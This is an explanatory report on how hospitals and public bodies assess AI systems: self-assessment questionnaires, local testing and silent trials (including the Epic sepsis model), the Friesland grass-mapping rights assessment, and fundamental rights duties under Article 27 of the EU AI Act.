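Suppose the invented hospital fills in a questionnaire about its booking software instead of calling in a panel. The argument against leaving it to the hospital runs as follows:

1. The manager who chose the software answers the questions. A poor result would delay a project that she has promised to the board, so she has a reason to read doubtful questions generously.
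2. She also decides whom to ask and what counts as part of the system. She includes the software and leaves out the registration desk, so the attendance form never comes up.
3. Even if she is scrupulous, she doesn't know how the vendor trained the model, and none of the people she asks takes the village bus.
4. The list covers every kind of AI. She spends an afternoon on cyber-attacks and carbon emissions and finds nothing specifically about appointments.
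5. Nobody outside reads her answers, so nobody asks what she meant by yes.

An outsider who reviewed the answers could correct some of the earlier mistakes, for instance by asking to see how the clinic records a patient who leaves early. Without such a review, answers that are too generous or uninformed go uncorrected.

Critics usually stress the first step, which has the weakest evidence. The Norwegian operator marked itself down on most requirements. Canada's scoring gives departments a reason to slant their answers, but no study has found a department doing so. A fair test would compare answers about similar systems from operators who face extra duties and operators who don't.

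There is better evidence that operators control what an assessment covers. Most of the Human Brain Project's researchers decided for themselves that the questions didn't apply to them. IRCC uses another tool, Chinook, that condenses visa files to help officers decide faster, and immigration lawyers have complained of generic refusals. Das and colleagues report that the department maintains Chinook is an Excel-based tool, not AI. That may well be correct, but losing evidence in a summary affects an applicant the same way whether or not AI produced the summary.

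Missing knowledge is the best-supported step, and it has little to do with honesty. It also affects outside assessments. The three outside researchers in Norway lacked the same documents as the operator, and the Copenhagen panel never got to see Corti's model. Bringing in outsiders doesn't solve the problem unless they have a right to the vendor's information.

Some questions don't fit the system being assessed, most obviously when an online shop is asked about a stop button. A hospital could write its own checklist with questions about clinics and patients, but it would then be choosing the questions it has to answer.

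Metcalf and colleagues argue, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, that an assessment creates accountability only if the operator has to answer to a body that can compel changes. Canada's peer reviewers can point out a wrong answer, but the department commissions the review. An operator using ALTAI doesn't have to show its results to anybody.

### What can be said for it

Operators know the setting. In the hospital's case, the crucial fact is on a form that the clerks fill in every day, and an outside panel would find it only by talking to them. A self-assessment that included a clerk could uncover it in ten minutes. The expert group's advice to include front-line staff is therefore probably more useful than most of its questions. Operators can ignore this advice, however, as the Norwegian operator did when it sent two senior people.

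A questionnaire also takes less time than a panel. Z-Inspection panels assessed five systems in their first two years. Stahl and Leach's survey was meant to take each person about 15 minutes and covered 97 of the Human Brain Project's tasks in a month, although the answers were often brief. Without self-assessment, most of the 409 systems in Canada's register would realistically not be assessed. A short, imperfect questionnaire can still identify the few systems that deserve a panel, provided that operators can't easily obtain a score that exempts their systems. Canada's levels serve roughly this purpose, which is why the deduction and the rule on unknown answers matter so much.

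The remaining reply is that people learn from answering the questions. The SHAPES teams wrote down responsibilities that had been vague, and the researchers in Norway came to understand the recommender better. But the people who praise the learning are mostly researchers, and the one operator who gave an opinion had learned very little. Neither Stahl and Leach nor Tokas and colleagues report that anybody changed a system because of the answers, and learning that changes nothing in the system does not help patients. In *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Young and Kneese (2025) consider the most important question to be how organisations respond to the evidence an assessment produces.

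These replies justify using questionnaires widely, but they give an outsider no reason to believe the answers. Random checks would help at modest cost. If an outside reviewer re-examined one in ten of Canada's Level I assessments, departments would have to be careful with all of them, because they wouldn't know which ones the reviewer would pick. The Treasury Board would also learn how often the evidence supports a department's answers.

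## Hospitals that review AI themselves before using it

Before introducing an AI tool, a hospital can run it on its own patients' records, ask staff how they would use it, and delay its introduction until someone has dealt with any problems. Such a review is usually still a self-assessment, but it can produce evidence that a general questionnaire can't.

### A checklist drawn from two difficult starts

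George Eliot Hospital, a district general hospital in the English town of Nuneaton, uses software that looks for fractures on X-rays and has piloted AI for prostate MRI scans. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* (Adesuyi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) turns the problems with both projects into a 46-item checklist for NHS hospitals to work through before using an AI system.

Staff had no clear procedure for cases where the fracture software and a doctor disagreed, and the team saw a risk of automation bias when an X-ray was borderline. Staff on some shifts were more confident with the software than staff on others. The software also disrupted work at first, and the team dealt with problems only as they came up. In the prostate project, nobody had confirmed how well the AI performed on local patients before the pilot began, and people disagreed about its role. The hospital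 also lacked rules for when to suspend a system. The checklist therefore requires a procedure for disagreements, training on when to overrule the software, a test of the whole workflow, a check of how well the AI performs on local patients, and rules for suspending a system.

The head of the clinical department that will use the system, or someone the department nominates, completes the checklist. Specialists in clinical safety, data protection, IT and audit contribute. If they can't agree, the matter goes to the hospital's clinical safety or digital governance group, and the hospital's usual management bodies make the final decision. It makes sense to put a clinician in charge, although that clinician may also have asked for the software. The list of contributors doesn't include patients or an ethicist.

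The hospital's own team then used the checklist to rate both projects as they were at the start. An item counted fully if in place and half if partly in place.

| Area | Items | Fracture software | Prostate MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and role of the system | 7 | 86% | 71% |
| Clinical safety and accountability | 7 | 86% | 71% |
| Testing on local patients | 6 | 67% | 50% |
| Staff training and behaviour | 5 | 60% | 40% |
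| Fit with workflow and equipment | 5 | 80% | 60% |
| Data protection and ethics | 6 | 100% | 100% |
| Purchasing, liability and cost | 5 | 80% | 80% |
| Monitoring and stop rules | 5 | 40% | 20% |

Overall, the fracture software had 76% of the items in place and the prostate project had 63%. These totals would be a poor basis for a decision, because a missing stop rule counts the same as a missing plan for ending the contract. Adesuyi and colleagues warn against using the percentages as pass marks.

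The oddest result is that both projects got full marks for data protection and ethics, although staff lacked training and nobody had decided when to switch a system off. Hospitals have long had to complete data protection paperwork, which may explain part of the score. The checklist seems to group ethics with data protection and to put many ethical problems under other headings.

Adesuyi and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings can't show that the checklist works. They drew its items from these two projects, so it was bound to detect the projects' problems. They plan to have independent raters use it at other NHS hospitals and to see whether the gaps it identifies predict later trouble.

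### An ethics entry in Parma

The University Hospital of Parma in northern Italy is developing BLOC-OP, an AI system for scheduling operations. Surgeons and anaesthetists currently meet every week and plan mostly by using the average length of each operation. BLOC-OP would use about 50 pieces of information on each patient, including times recorded by a Bluetooth tag attached to the patient's file. The project planned to collect data on 1,200 patients over six months.

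In *Applying the Model for Assessing the Value of AI (MAS-AI) Framework*, Bellini, Calabrò and colleagues (2025) assessed the project from its protocol, before any clinical use. MAS-AI, which Danish researchers created for medical imaging, covers nine domains in two steps. Assessors first describe the health problem, the technology, the ethical aspects and the legal aspects. They then evaluate safety, clinical effects, costs, organisation and patients' perspectives. Five further questions concern how the team works.

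The ethics entry records that the project follows Good Clinical Practice and the Declaration of Helsinki, the international standards for research on people, and that an ethics committee may inspect its data. Bellini and colleagues add that the project team did not address ethical issues specific to AI. Their summary table lists only the two standards, so a manager who read just the table would miss the omission.

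According to the legal entry, the team consulted lawyers who specialise in AI, adapted the consent forms and concluded that a scheduling tool is not a medical device and needs no CE mark. The entry leaves out what the lawyers advised and who would be liable if a schedule caused harm.

Both Parma entries mostly cover whether the hospital can run the project, not whether it should. *High-reward, high-risk technologies?* (Corfmat, Martineau and Régis, 2025) treats the second question as the ethical one. An ethicist might have asked who would wait longer under a more efficient schedule. For instance, operations on frail patients may be harder to predict, so software designed to fill every hour might tend to postpone them.

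According to the assessment's technology entry, the designers emphasised human oversight, but the organisational entry describes the goal as a system that plans "in a completely autonomous manner". The two may be compatible if a person approves the finished plan, but the assessment doesn't explain how that would work.

MAS-AI also includes a question about whether the team had a devil's advocate. The project team answered that some members had been potentially sceptical and joined once they knew the project better. People who are already persuaded are not ideal for this role.

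Bellini and colleagues filled in all nine domains and conclude that the framework can work for scheduling software and in Italy. But any hospital could fill in the ethics domain by naming the standards its clinical research must already follow. Bellini and colleagues acknowledge that the level of evidence is low because the protocol describes only intentions.

### Estimating usefulness at Stanford

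Stanford Health Care, the university's hospital system, runs a more demanding review called FURM, for "fair, useful and reliable models". *Standing on FURM Ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes how its data science team assesses a tool before adoption by simulating how useful it would be, projecting its finances, checking whether the hospital's computers can run it and planning how to monitor it. The ethics reviewers interview people with a stake in the tool and look for conflicts between their values.

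The simulations start from the idea that a prediction helps only if somebody can act on it. The invented hospital's booking software shows why this matters. In the vendor's test on 1,000 appointments, the software flagged 160, of which patients missed 120. Suppose the hospital gives up double booking and has a clerk phone flagged patients instead, but she has time for only 60 calls:

1. Three quarters of the flagged patients would miss their appointment, so she reaches 45 of them.
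2. If a third of those cancel when she calls, she frees 15 slots.
3. Without the software, 60 calls to patients chosen at random would reach 12 who were going to miss their appointment, and free four slots.
4. The software's contribution is therefore 11 slots per 1,000 appointments.

Interviews provide some of the numbers for the simulation and can also show that it is comparing the wrong options. If the clerk explains that half the patients don't answer the phone during working hours, the estimated gain falls to between five and six slots. A patient from one of the villages might say that she misses appointments because of the bus, in which case a later appointment would help her more than a phone call.

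Stanford's team assessed six tools, including one that searches patient records for signs of undiagnosed peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. Two of the six moved into planning and implementation. This is some evidence that not every tool passes the review, though a tool can also stall because of money or because a manager leaves.

### The Epic sepsis model

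The best-known argument for testing software on local patients comes from a tool that hundreds of American hospitals were already using. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic patient records, offered its customers a model that estimated each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment is very important.

Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

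Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays. At the study's alert threshold, the model would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays and caught 843 of the sepsis cases, or 33%. About 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received antibiotics promptly, so the model would have flagged about 38 stays for each patient whose treatment it might have sped up. So many false alerts could also cause alert fatigue.

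Epic revised the model in 2022. According to the health news site STAT, the company changed the model's inputs and its definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) later found a further problem with the older version, also using Michigan's records. The model did well when the researchers counted scores from the entire stay, but its AUC fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It was close to chance when they left out everything after doctors had begun to act on a suspicion, for instance by ordering a blood culture. The model had apparently learned a good deal from the doctors' behaviour. Copenhagen's software may have benefited similarly from the dispatchers' questions.

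A hospital that repeats a vendor's test on its own patients could still miss this. It also has to decide when a prediction would be useful and count only the predictions the model made before then.

### Running a model silently

In a silent trial, a model processes live data but staff don't see its output, so it can't affect patients' care. The hospital records each prediction and later compares it with what happened. According to *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of AI for predicting sepsis after abdominal surgery, a silent trial can test whether the data arrives in time, how reliable the technology is, how many alerts staff would receive and how accurate the predictions are.

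*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts whether a swollen kidney in an infant is due to a blockage. Its AUC was 0.90 in development but 0.50, no better than chance, in the first silent trial. The team found changes in the children's ages, the side on which blocked kidneys occurred, and the format of the images. After corrections, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further sets of silent data. A review panel might have asked whether image formats could change, but it could not have found out through discussion that the model had stopped working.

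At the invented hospital, the software could flag patients every night for two months while clerks booked as usual. The hospital might discover that some cancellations reach the database two days late, so the software flags people who have already cancelled. If the trial ran long enough, the hospital could also compare how often the software is wrong about villagers and about other patients. If 1,000 appointments produce 160 flags and a tenth of those concern villagers, the comparison rests on 16 people, which is too few to tell whether the software is wrong about a quarter of the villagers it flags or half.

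However, the silent trial would not reveal the worst fault, because the harm comes from the clinic's response to the predictions, which the trial deliberately removes. Clerks wouldn't double-book during it, so villagers would see the doctor after a short wait, and nobody would go home unseen and be recorded as a no-show. For the same reason, the trial can't show automation bias. The hospital would still need to talk to the clerks beforehand, then introduce double booking in one clinic and watch what happens.

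A silent trial of a sepsis model can also be uncomfortable, because a patient may deteriorate after an alert that nobody saw. That patient receives the same care as before while the model is unproven, but the hospital should decide in advance what results would justify ending the trial early.

### How many hospitals test their models

The newest national figures on testing come from a 2024 survey by the American Hospital Association. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed the answers of hospitals with predictive AI in their patient record systems:

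| | Most or all models | Some or a few | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested for accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Tested for bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluated or monitored after introduction | 58% | 20% | 18% |

Testing had increased since 2023, when 63% of hospitals had tested most or all of their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Very few hospitals said they tested nothing. But at a fifth of hospitals, the respondent didn't know whether anyone had checked for bias, even though the survey was meant for whoever knew most about the hospital's IT.

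Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, used the same survey but included hospitals whose models run outside the record system. They specify that the tests used the hospital's or health system's own data. By their count, 66% had tested most or all of their models for accuracy and 53% for bias. About a third had done neither test nor any later monitoring for most of their models.

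Both sets of figures come from hospitals' own reports, and only about half of the hospitals responded. A hospital that said it "tested for bias" might have compared patient groups thoroughly or only glanced at a chart. The figures also don't show how often a test led a hospital to reject a model.

The fictional hospital uses AI to predict no-shows, which helps with scheduling. Scheduling is one of the fastest-growing uses of predictive AI in hospitals, and the share of hospitals with predictive AI that use it for this purpose rose from 51% to 67% in a year.

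The 2024 figures on testing cover only predictive models and may quickly go out of date. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 61% of hospitals in the 2025 survey had generative AI in their record systems, up from 32% a year earlier, but they give no new figures on testing. UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (August 2026), based on a survey of just over two dozen health system leaders, reports significant gaps in validation and testing environments.

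### When the hospital is developer, user and reviewer

The hospital in Parma helped assess the scheduling system that it developed and intends to use. The other assessors included members of the Danish team behind MAS-AI, who had an interest in showing that their framework works elsewhere. Nobody involved had much reason to look for a result that would stop the project, though this doesn't mean that anyone was dishonest.

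Richwine and colleagues found that 55% of American hospitals with predictive AI used models they had developed themselves, though that figure may include adapted commercial products. Researchers quoted in *Healthcare Innovation* pointed out that federal regulation did not cover such models, so the hospital's own review may be the only one some of them receive.

A hospital that builds its own model can inspect the code and the training data, which the panel in Copenhagen and the online shop in Norway could not do. The reviewers with the best access are often the ones with the most to lose from a bad result. Michigan's study of the sepsis model suggests that using a model is less of a conflict of interest than developing it, since the hospital system had bought the model and its researchers still published an unflattering result. This is only one case, though, and hospitals that get bad results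 for their own software may not publish them.

A committee from several professions can take the decision away from the people who want the project to go ahead. It can also add knowledge that a project team may lack, such as a nurse's experience of what happens on night shifts. Chang and colleagues report that 66% of hospitals with predictive AI had a committee or task force responsible for evaluating it, while 60% gave department heads responsibility, and many did both. These groups vary considerably in how they work. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* summarises interviews at academic medical centres, which found that some had well-defined procedures, some had emerging procedures and some relied on personal relationships.

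*Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital “In-House” Medical Device Development and Implementation* (Schönfelder, Eberlein-Gonska and colleagues, 2026) recommends that hospitals building their own AI involve managers, clinicians, employee representatives, developers and specialists in quality and regulation. Employee representatives are useful because dispatchers or clerks may worry that the software will monitor them. Patients had a smaller part in drawing up this advice. The workshops treated the experts as potential patients too, and two patient organisations gave feedback.

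A hospital committee also needs more options than yes and no. In *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025) propose sorting tools by the risk of introducing them. Staff could use a low-risk tool with routine monitoring. Higher-risk tools would need closer supervision, stronger evidence and approval from a research ethics committee. The hospital committee could then allow a silent trial without committing the hospital to anything further.

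A committee still has a conflict of interest if the project's leader chairs it or its members all report to the manager who bought the software. Developers should answer the committee's questions but not vote. The committee should be able to delay a project, and it should record its reasons so that somebody can later compare them with what happened. At least one member should come from outside the hospital. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a review of governance frameworks, cites a proposal by Parker and colleagues to combine the hospital's own evaluation with third-party assurance reviews.

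Small hospitals may not have enough specialists to review AI themselves. Chang and colleagues found that larger hospitals and those in a hospital group were more likely to test models locally. A small hospital could ask a larger neighbour's committee to review its software. The neighbour would have no reason to defend a purchase it hadn't made, but it would have to test the software on the smaller hospital's patients, because a good result on its own patients might not apply to them.

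## Fundamental rights assessments in Friesland and in EU law

A fundamental rights assessment examines whether using an AI system would infringe anyone's rights. A hospital can't learn this by testing how often a model is right about its own patients. Assessors go through rights that the law already recognises, such as privacy, equal treatment and the right to be given reasons for an official decision, and examine how the system could affect each one. The Dutch government recommends such an assessment to public bodies, and EU law will require many operators to carry one out from December 2027.

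### Mapping grass from satellite images

Grass is displacing heather on the heaths of Friesland, a province in the northern Netherlands. Nitrogen pollution, partly from farms, feeds two grasses in particular, purple moor grass and wavy hair-grass. The province is legally required to monitor biodiversity in its nature reserves, but ecologists map the vegetation on foot only about once every 12 years. The province therefore commissioned a company to develop software that maps the two grasses from free satellite images, so that it could check every year.

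A Z-Inspection panel assessed the prototype between May 2022 and January 2023, before anyone used the software to make policy. It worked with the province and Rijks ICT Gilde, a group of IT specialists in the Dutch central government. *Lessons Learned in Performing a Trustworthy AI and Fundamental Rights Assessment* (Boonstra, Bruneault and colleagues, 2024) describes the work of three groups, which dealt with the technology, the ecology, and ethics and fundamental rights. The technical group had access to the code and the data, which the Copenhagen panel did not have.

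The software divides the land into squares of 10 by 10 metres. For each square, it uses a year of satellite measurements of light in several parts of the spectrum to choose one of six levels of grass cover, from 0% to 70–100%. It learned to do this from maps drawn by ecologists.

### What the accuracy figures compare

Interoperable Europe reports that the software was more accurate than human-made maps, at 80% against 65%. Boonstra and colleagues give ranges of 70–90% for the software and 60–70% for the maps. The software's figure comes from a report by the company that built it, and the leaders of the field team gave the figure for the maps verbally. The panel's ecologists accepted the comparison and considered the software the better way to locate the two grasses.

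The comparison is weaker than it looks because the developers counted a result as correct whenever the software and the ecologist put the grass cover on the same side of 50%. If one estimated 5% grass in a square and the other 35%, that counted as agreement. One of the software's six levels, 40–70%, also spans the 50% threshold.

The province's accuracy target also treats the latest ecologists' maps as the right answers. If those maps are right only 65% of the time, a program can agree with them and still be wrong. Suppose the 80% measures agreement with the maps, and take 100 squares:

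1. The map is right about 65 squares and wrong about 35.
2. The software agrees with the map on 80 squares and disagrees on 20.
3. If the map was wrong about all 20 of those, the software is right about 65 + 20 = 85 squares.
4. If the map was right about all 20, the software is right about 65 − 20 = 45 squares.

The same 80% could therefore come from software that is much better or much worse than the maps. Much worse is unlikely, because ecologists who examined the results found that the software almost always recognised areas that were clearly overgrown or clearly intact. Its performance on the areas in between is uncertain. The panel proposed a good test for the next mapping, in which one ecologist would work without seeing the software's results and another would check them against the satellite images and on the ground.

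### Readiness level 6

The province put the prototype at technology readiness level 6 and the technical group agreed. That means it had worked in a realistic test environment but was not ready for operational use. To reach level 7, the developers would have to show how it performs across varied areas. The panel found several obstacles:

- There was little training data, and it came from areas near moorland that ecologists had picked by hand. Nobody had shown that the software works elsewhere. Squares close to each other had also ended up in both the training data and the test data, which may have made the results look better than they were.
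- The ecologists' maps were years older than the newest satellite images. With field checks only once every 12 years, nobody could reliably estimate how the software performs in the years between. The developers said that it needed recalibrating every year, but it was unclear what data they would use.
- The software maps only two species. Local ecologists pointed out that other plants also show whether a heath is healthy, and grass can spread for reasons other than nitrogen.
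- The province hadn't decided how to use the software. It could fill in the years between full mappings, or ecologists could map a small part of the land more often and leave the rest to the software. The second plan depends much more on how well the software copes with unfamiliar areas.

The uncertainty about species also affects the financial case. Fieldwork costs about €10 million, but the ecologists who do it record far more than two grasses, so the province can't simply compare that sum with the price of the software.

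The software tends to miss grass but rarely reports grass that isn't there, and two of the working groups judged this differently. The ecologists on the panel welcomed it as "conservative", since the province wouldn't waste money restoring healthy heath. The ethics and rights group was concerned that missed grass could leave the heath with too little protection. Each group is right about a different use of the software. A ranger who visits the places it flags will seldom make the trip for nothing, but an official who assumes an unflagged heath is healthy may be badly misled.

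### How FRAIA works

The panel used the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA) for the rights part of the assessment. Utrecht University developed FRAIA for the Dutch interior ministry in 2021, according to *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024). Public bodies can use it when they are considering developing, buying or using an algorithm, or to evaluate one they already have.

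FRAIA has four parts. In the first three, a team from several disciplines discusses why the organisation wants an algorithm, what the algorithm should do and how people will use it, in that order. The fourth part covers fundamental rights and has seven steps. The invented hospital could apply them to its double-booking software like this:

| Step | Question | Possible answer for the booking software |
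|---|---|---|
| 1. Fundamental right | Does the algorithm affect a right? | Equal treatment, if patients from the villages wait longer |
| 2. Legislation | Do specific laws apply? | Equal-treatment and data protection law |
| 3. Seriousness | How serious is the infringement? | An hour's wait, and for some patients no consultation |
| 4. Objectives | What is the algorithm for? | Filling the fifth of slots that patients leave empty |
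| 5. Suitability | Does it achieve this? | Partly, though a quarter of flagged patients turn up |
| 6. Necessity | Would something milder work? | A phone call the day before |
| 7. Proportionality | Do the objectives justify the effect on rights? | Hardly, if the phone call fills as many slots |

The last three steps are the most useful here because they lead the hospital to ask whether it needs the software at all. The hospital could also ask that in an ordinary ethical assessment, but FRAIA makes the question a fixed step.

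The Friesland panel used only the first and third steps, and covered the other questions in its wider assessment to avoid repeating work. It also found FRAIA's four-level scale of seriousness too complex and replaced it with advice on reducing the risks. The pilot therefore can't show how well the full procedure works. Boonstra and colleagues quote a warning that people without training in human rights may find FRAIA too demanding.

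Broader evidence comes from 15 other projects at Dutch public bodies. Digital Government's *FRAIA Useful Tool for Human Rights Conversation* (2024) reports that participants often had a good impression of FRAIA, although some had been sceptical. Privacy-Web's *IAMA nuttig hulpmiddel voor gesprek over mensenrechten*, which uses FRAIA's Dutch abbreviation, adds that they sometimes found it time-consuming and some of the questions less relevant. Both reports describe the same evaluation, carried out by Utrecht University, which developed the tool, and Rijks ICT Gilde. A later journal article announced by Data School (2025), a group at the same university, draws on the same 15 projects.

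According to the panel, FRAIA gives little guidance on avoiding conflicts of interest, who should receive the results or checking whether claims are supported by evidence. The panel filled these gaps with Z-Inspection's rules. It also widened FRAIA's purpose. The tool is used to identify rights that an algorithm might infringe, but the province wanted its software to promote one, the right to a healthy living environment. The panel treated that aim as a claim that needed evidence.

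### Farmers and the limits of a list of rights

The panel examined five groups of rights and found that the software could affect two of them. Its effect on the right to a healthy living environment could be good or bad, depending mostly on its accuracy. The right to good administration, which includes the right to reasons for a decision, could suffer if officials relied on maps they couldn't explain. Personal autonomy, data protection and territorial privacy appeared safe. The panel based its privacy findings partly on the fact that each pixel covers at least 10 by 10 metres, so nobody can recognise a person.

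The most difficult findings concerned farmers, about whom the software holds no data. If its maps led to stricter limits on fertiliser or livestock, farmers could lose income and some of their freedom to run their farms as they choose. The panel thought that this would not legally infringe their right to personal autonomy, and that the government would be responsible for any new rule. The effect on farmers still matters ethically. The panel asked whether it would be fair to single out farmers when some of the nitrogen comes from elsewhere, and why the government would target them rather than, for instance, car drivers.

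Boonstra and colleagues conclude from cases like this that a rights assessment is narrower than an ethical one. Even a right to a healthy environment belongs to people, so an assessment has to account for the heath's other species in some other way. But rights have an advantage over the seven requirements because they are closely tied to enforceable law. A farmer who lost a permit because of a satellite map couldn't do much with the principle of transparency, but might be able to demand reasons in court.

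The panel advised the province not to use the software for decisions about individuals, such as permits, and to involve the people affected. Its report has 24 authors, none of whom represents farmers.

When the panel published its report, the province was not using the software for policy, partly because it was an experiment and partly because of the panel's concerns. Interoperable Europe still lists it as in development. The province had also acted on some of the technical advice. It had written a short guide to how the method works and how well it performs, defined its measures of success, and begun to report accuracy for places and years outside the training data. This is a better record of action than Copenhagen's or Brescia's, although the province's own staff helped write it. It lists no similar steps to involve farmers.

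### What Article 27 requires

Friesland volunteered for its assessment. Under Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, many operators will have no choice. The duty applies to "high-risk" systems that the Act lists by use in its Annex III, which covers areas such as recruitment, education, policing and access to public services. It falls on deployers, the operators that use a system. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, an online edition of the text, shows which of them must carry out an assessment before they deploy such a system:

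- bodies governed by public law, such as a public hospital
- private organisations that provide public services
- any operator that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

Systems that control critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, are exempt. The assessment has six required parts. An ambulance service that wanted software to help sort emergency calls might begin them as follows:

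| Required content | What the ambulance service might write |
|---|---|
| The process in which the operator will use the system | Dispatchers see an alert during the call and question the caller again |
| How long and how often | Every call, day and night, for a three-year contract |
| The people and groups likely to be affected | Patients, callers, and people waiting for another ambulance |
| The specific risks of harm to them | More missed emergencies when callers speak little of the local language |
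| Human oversight | The dispatcher decides, and a supervisor reviews disputed calls |
| What happens if harm occurs, including governance and complaints | A named manager can switch the alerts off, and families can complain to her |

The list has no equivalent of FRAIA's fifth and sixth steps, so the ambulance service doesn't have to explain why it needs the software or what else it considered. Article 27 also doesn't require it to test the software. The service has to take into account the information the vendor supplies, and may rely on an earlier assessment of a similar case, including one by the vendor.

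The duty applies to the first use of a system. The operator has to update the information if it later judges that any of the six parts is out of date. There is no fixed interval for updates.

After the assessment, the operator notifies the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. Under the amended text of *Article 27*, the notification must include a completed official template. The authority doesn't have to approve or even read the assessment before the operator starts using the system. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can obtain the documents through the authority if they need them for their work.

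Article 27 doesn't require operators to publish the assessment or to consult the people affected. Other provisions of the Act require public authorities, but not private operators, to enter a summary of the findings in an EU database, most of which is open to the public. Article 27 isn't on the Act's list of duties with EU-wide maximum fines, so the penalty for skipping an assessment will depend mainly on national law.

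### A later date and a missing template

The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 8 July 2026, the EU adopted an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. The reasons given in the regulation are delays to technical standards and to the appointment of national authorities.

Most systems already in use come under the rules only if their design changes significantly after the new date, but vendors and operators of systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is unclear how this deadline fits with the assessment duty, which is tied to first use. An emergency service that has run the same software since 2020 might have to write its assessment ten years late, or might argue that it never has to write one.

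The amendment also lets operators refer to their data protection impact assessment, or copy parts of it, where the two overlap. This saves work and is harmless if the operator copies only the relevant parts. But an assessment made up mostly of copied passages about personal data would have missed the effects on Friesland's farmers, because the software processes no personal data.

The template doesn't seem to exist yet. The amended Article 27 still requires the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for AI, to develop a questionnaire but sets no deadline, although the same amendment sets one for a template on monitoring systems after their sale. In the summer of 2026, Aona AI's *AI Impact Assessment Template*, a vendor's guide, described the official questionnaire as still in development, and there has been no public sign of it since. Operators who want to start early can use researchers'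 proposals, such as *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024), which sets out key elements for a model template.

### Two hospital systems, two sets of checks

Suppose a public hospital that also runs the local ambulance service buys two AI systems. One sorts emergency calls by urgency. The other is a medical device that scores chest X-rays, much like the software in Brescia.

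The call software comes under Annex III. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* quotes the relevant point, which covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, sets priorities for sending help, or triages emergency patients. Because the hospital is a public body, it must carry out a fundamental rights assessment.

The X-ray software is high-risk for another reason. The Act's Annex I lists EU product laws, including the one on medical devices, and AI in a product covered by one of these laws is high-risk if an outside body must check the product before sale. Article 27 covers only the systems in Annex III, so the hospital doesn't have to assess how the X-ray software affects patients' rights.

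| | Call software, if not a medical device | X-ray software |
|---|---|---|
| Why it is high-risk | Its use is in Annex III | It is a medical device that needs an outside check |
| Who checks the product before sale | The vendor | Normally an outside body |
| Fundamental rights assessment by the hospital | Yes | No |
| AI Act's high-risk rules apply from | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The outside body is a "notified body", an organisation that a member state has authorised to test products. It examines the maker's evidence that the device is safe and performs as intended. From August 2028 the same procedure will also cover the AI Act's requirements, such as those on training data, human oversight and accuracy. Some of these requirements may be reduced, because the European Union has told the Commission to specify by August 2027 where device law already protects people equally well.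 The hospital may also need a data protection impact assessment, since X-rays are health data.

Among Annex III systems, the Act currently provides for notified bodies only for biometric ones, such as face recognition. The vendor of the call software therefore checks its own product and the hospital assesses its own use of it, with nobody from outside involved before the first call. The X-ray software gets an outside check of the product, but nobody has to write down how its use in this hospital might affect patients' rights. In Brescia, several of the panel's concerns were about the hospital's own choices, such as when radiologists see the software's score. The Act gives the hospital general duties to follow the vendor's instructions and have competent people oversee the system, but these are narrower than a rights assessment.

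Some systems are both medical devices and on the Annex III list. The Copenhagen panel thought the cardiac-arrest software was very likely a medical device, and the software also evaluates emergency calls. Under the amendment, the vendor of such a system follows the procedure for medical devices. The operator still seems to need to do an assessment under Article 27, because the system remains on the Annex III list, so patients would have both protections.

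A vendor can also exempt a system listed in Annex III by concluding that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work. The vendor has to register the system and document its reasons, which authorities can ask to see. If the vendor is right, the hospital no longer has a duty under Article 27, but if the vendor is wrong, the hospital may never consider the questions, much like the researchers in the Human Brain Project who ruled themselves out.

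Two systems that deserve an assessment probably aren't high-risk. Annex III doesn't include environmental monitoring, so Friesland would have had no duty to assess its maps. It does include AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for health care, but the invented hospital's booking software only predicts who will turn up. A lawyer for the village patients could argue that sharing a slot reduces their access to care, though that would be a stretch.

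### A minimum duty or self-assessment made law?

Supporters of Article 27 see it as a minimum standard. Voluntary assessments attract operators who already care about ethics, and Boonstra and colleagues write that Friesland needed courage to let outsiders examine its work and publish the results. They also report a common suspicion that large companies like ethical charters because they may keep binding laws away. Under Article 27, an unwilling hospital has to identify the people its system could harm and say who will deal with their complaints. If it leaves a risk out of its assessment, a regulator or a court can later ask why.

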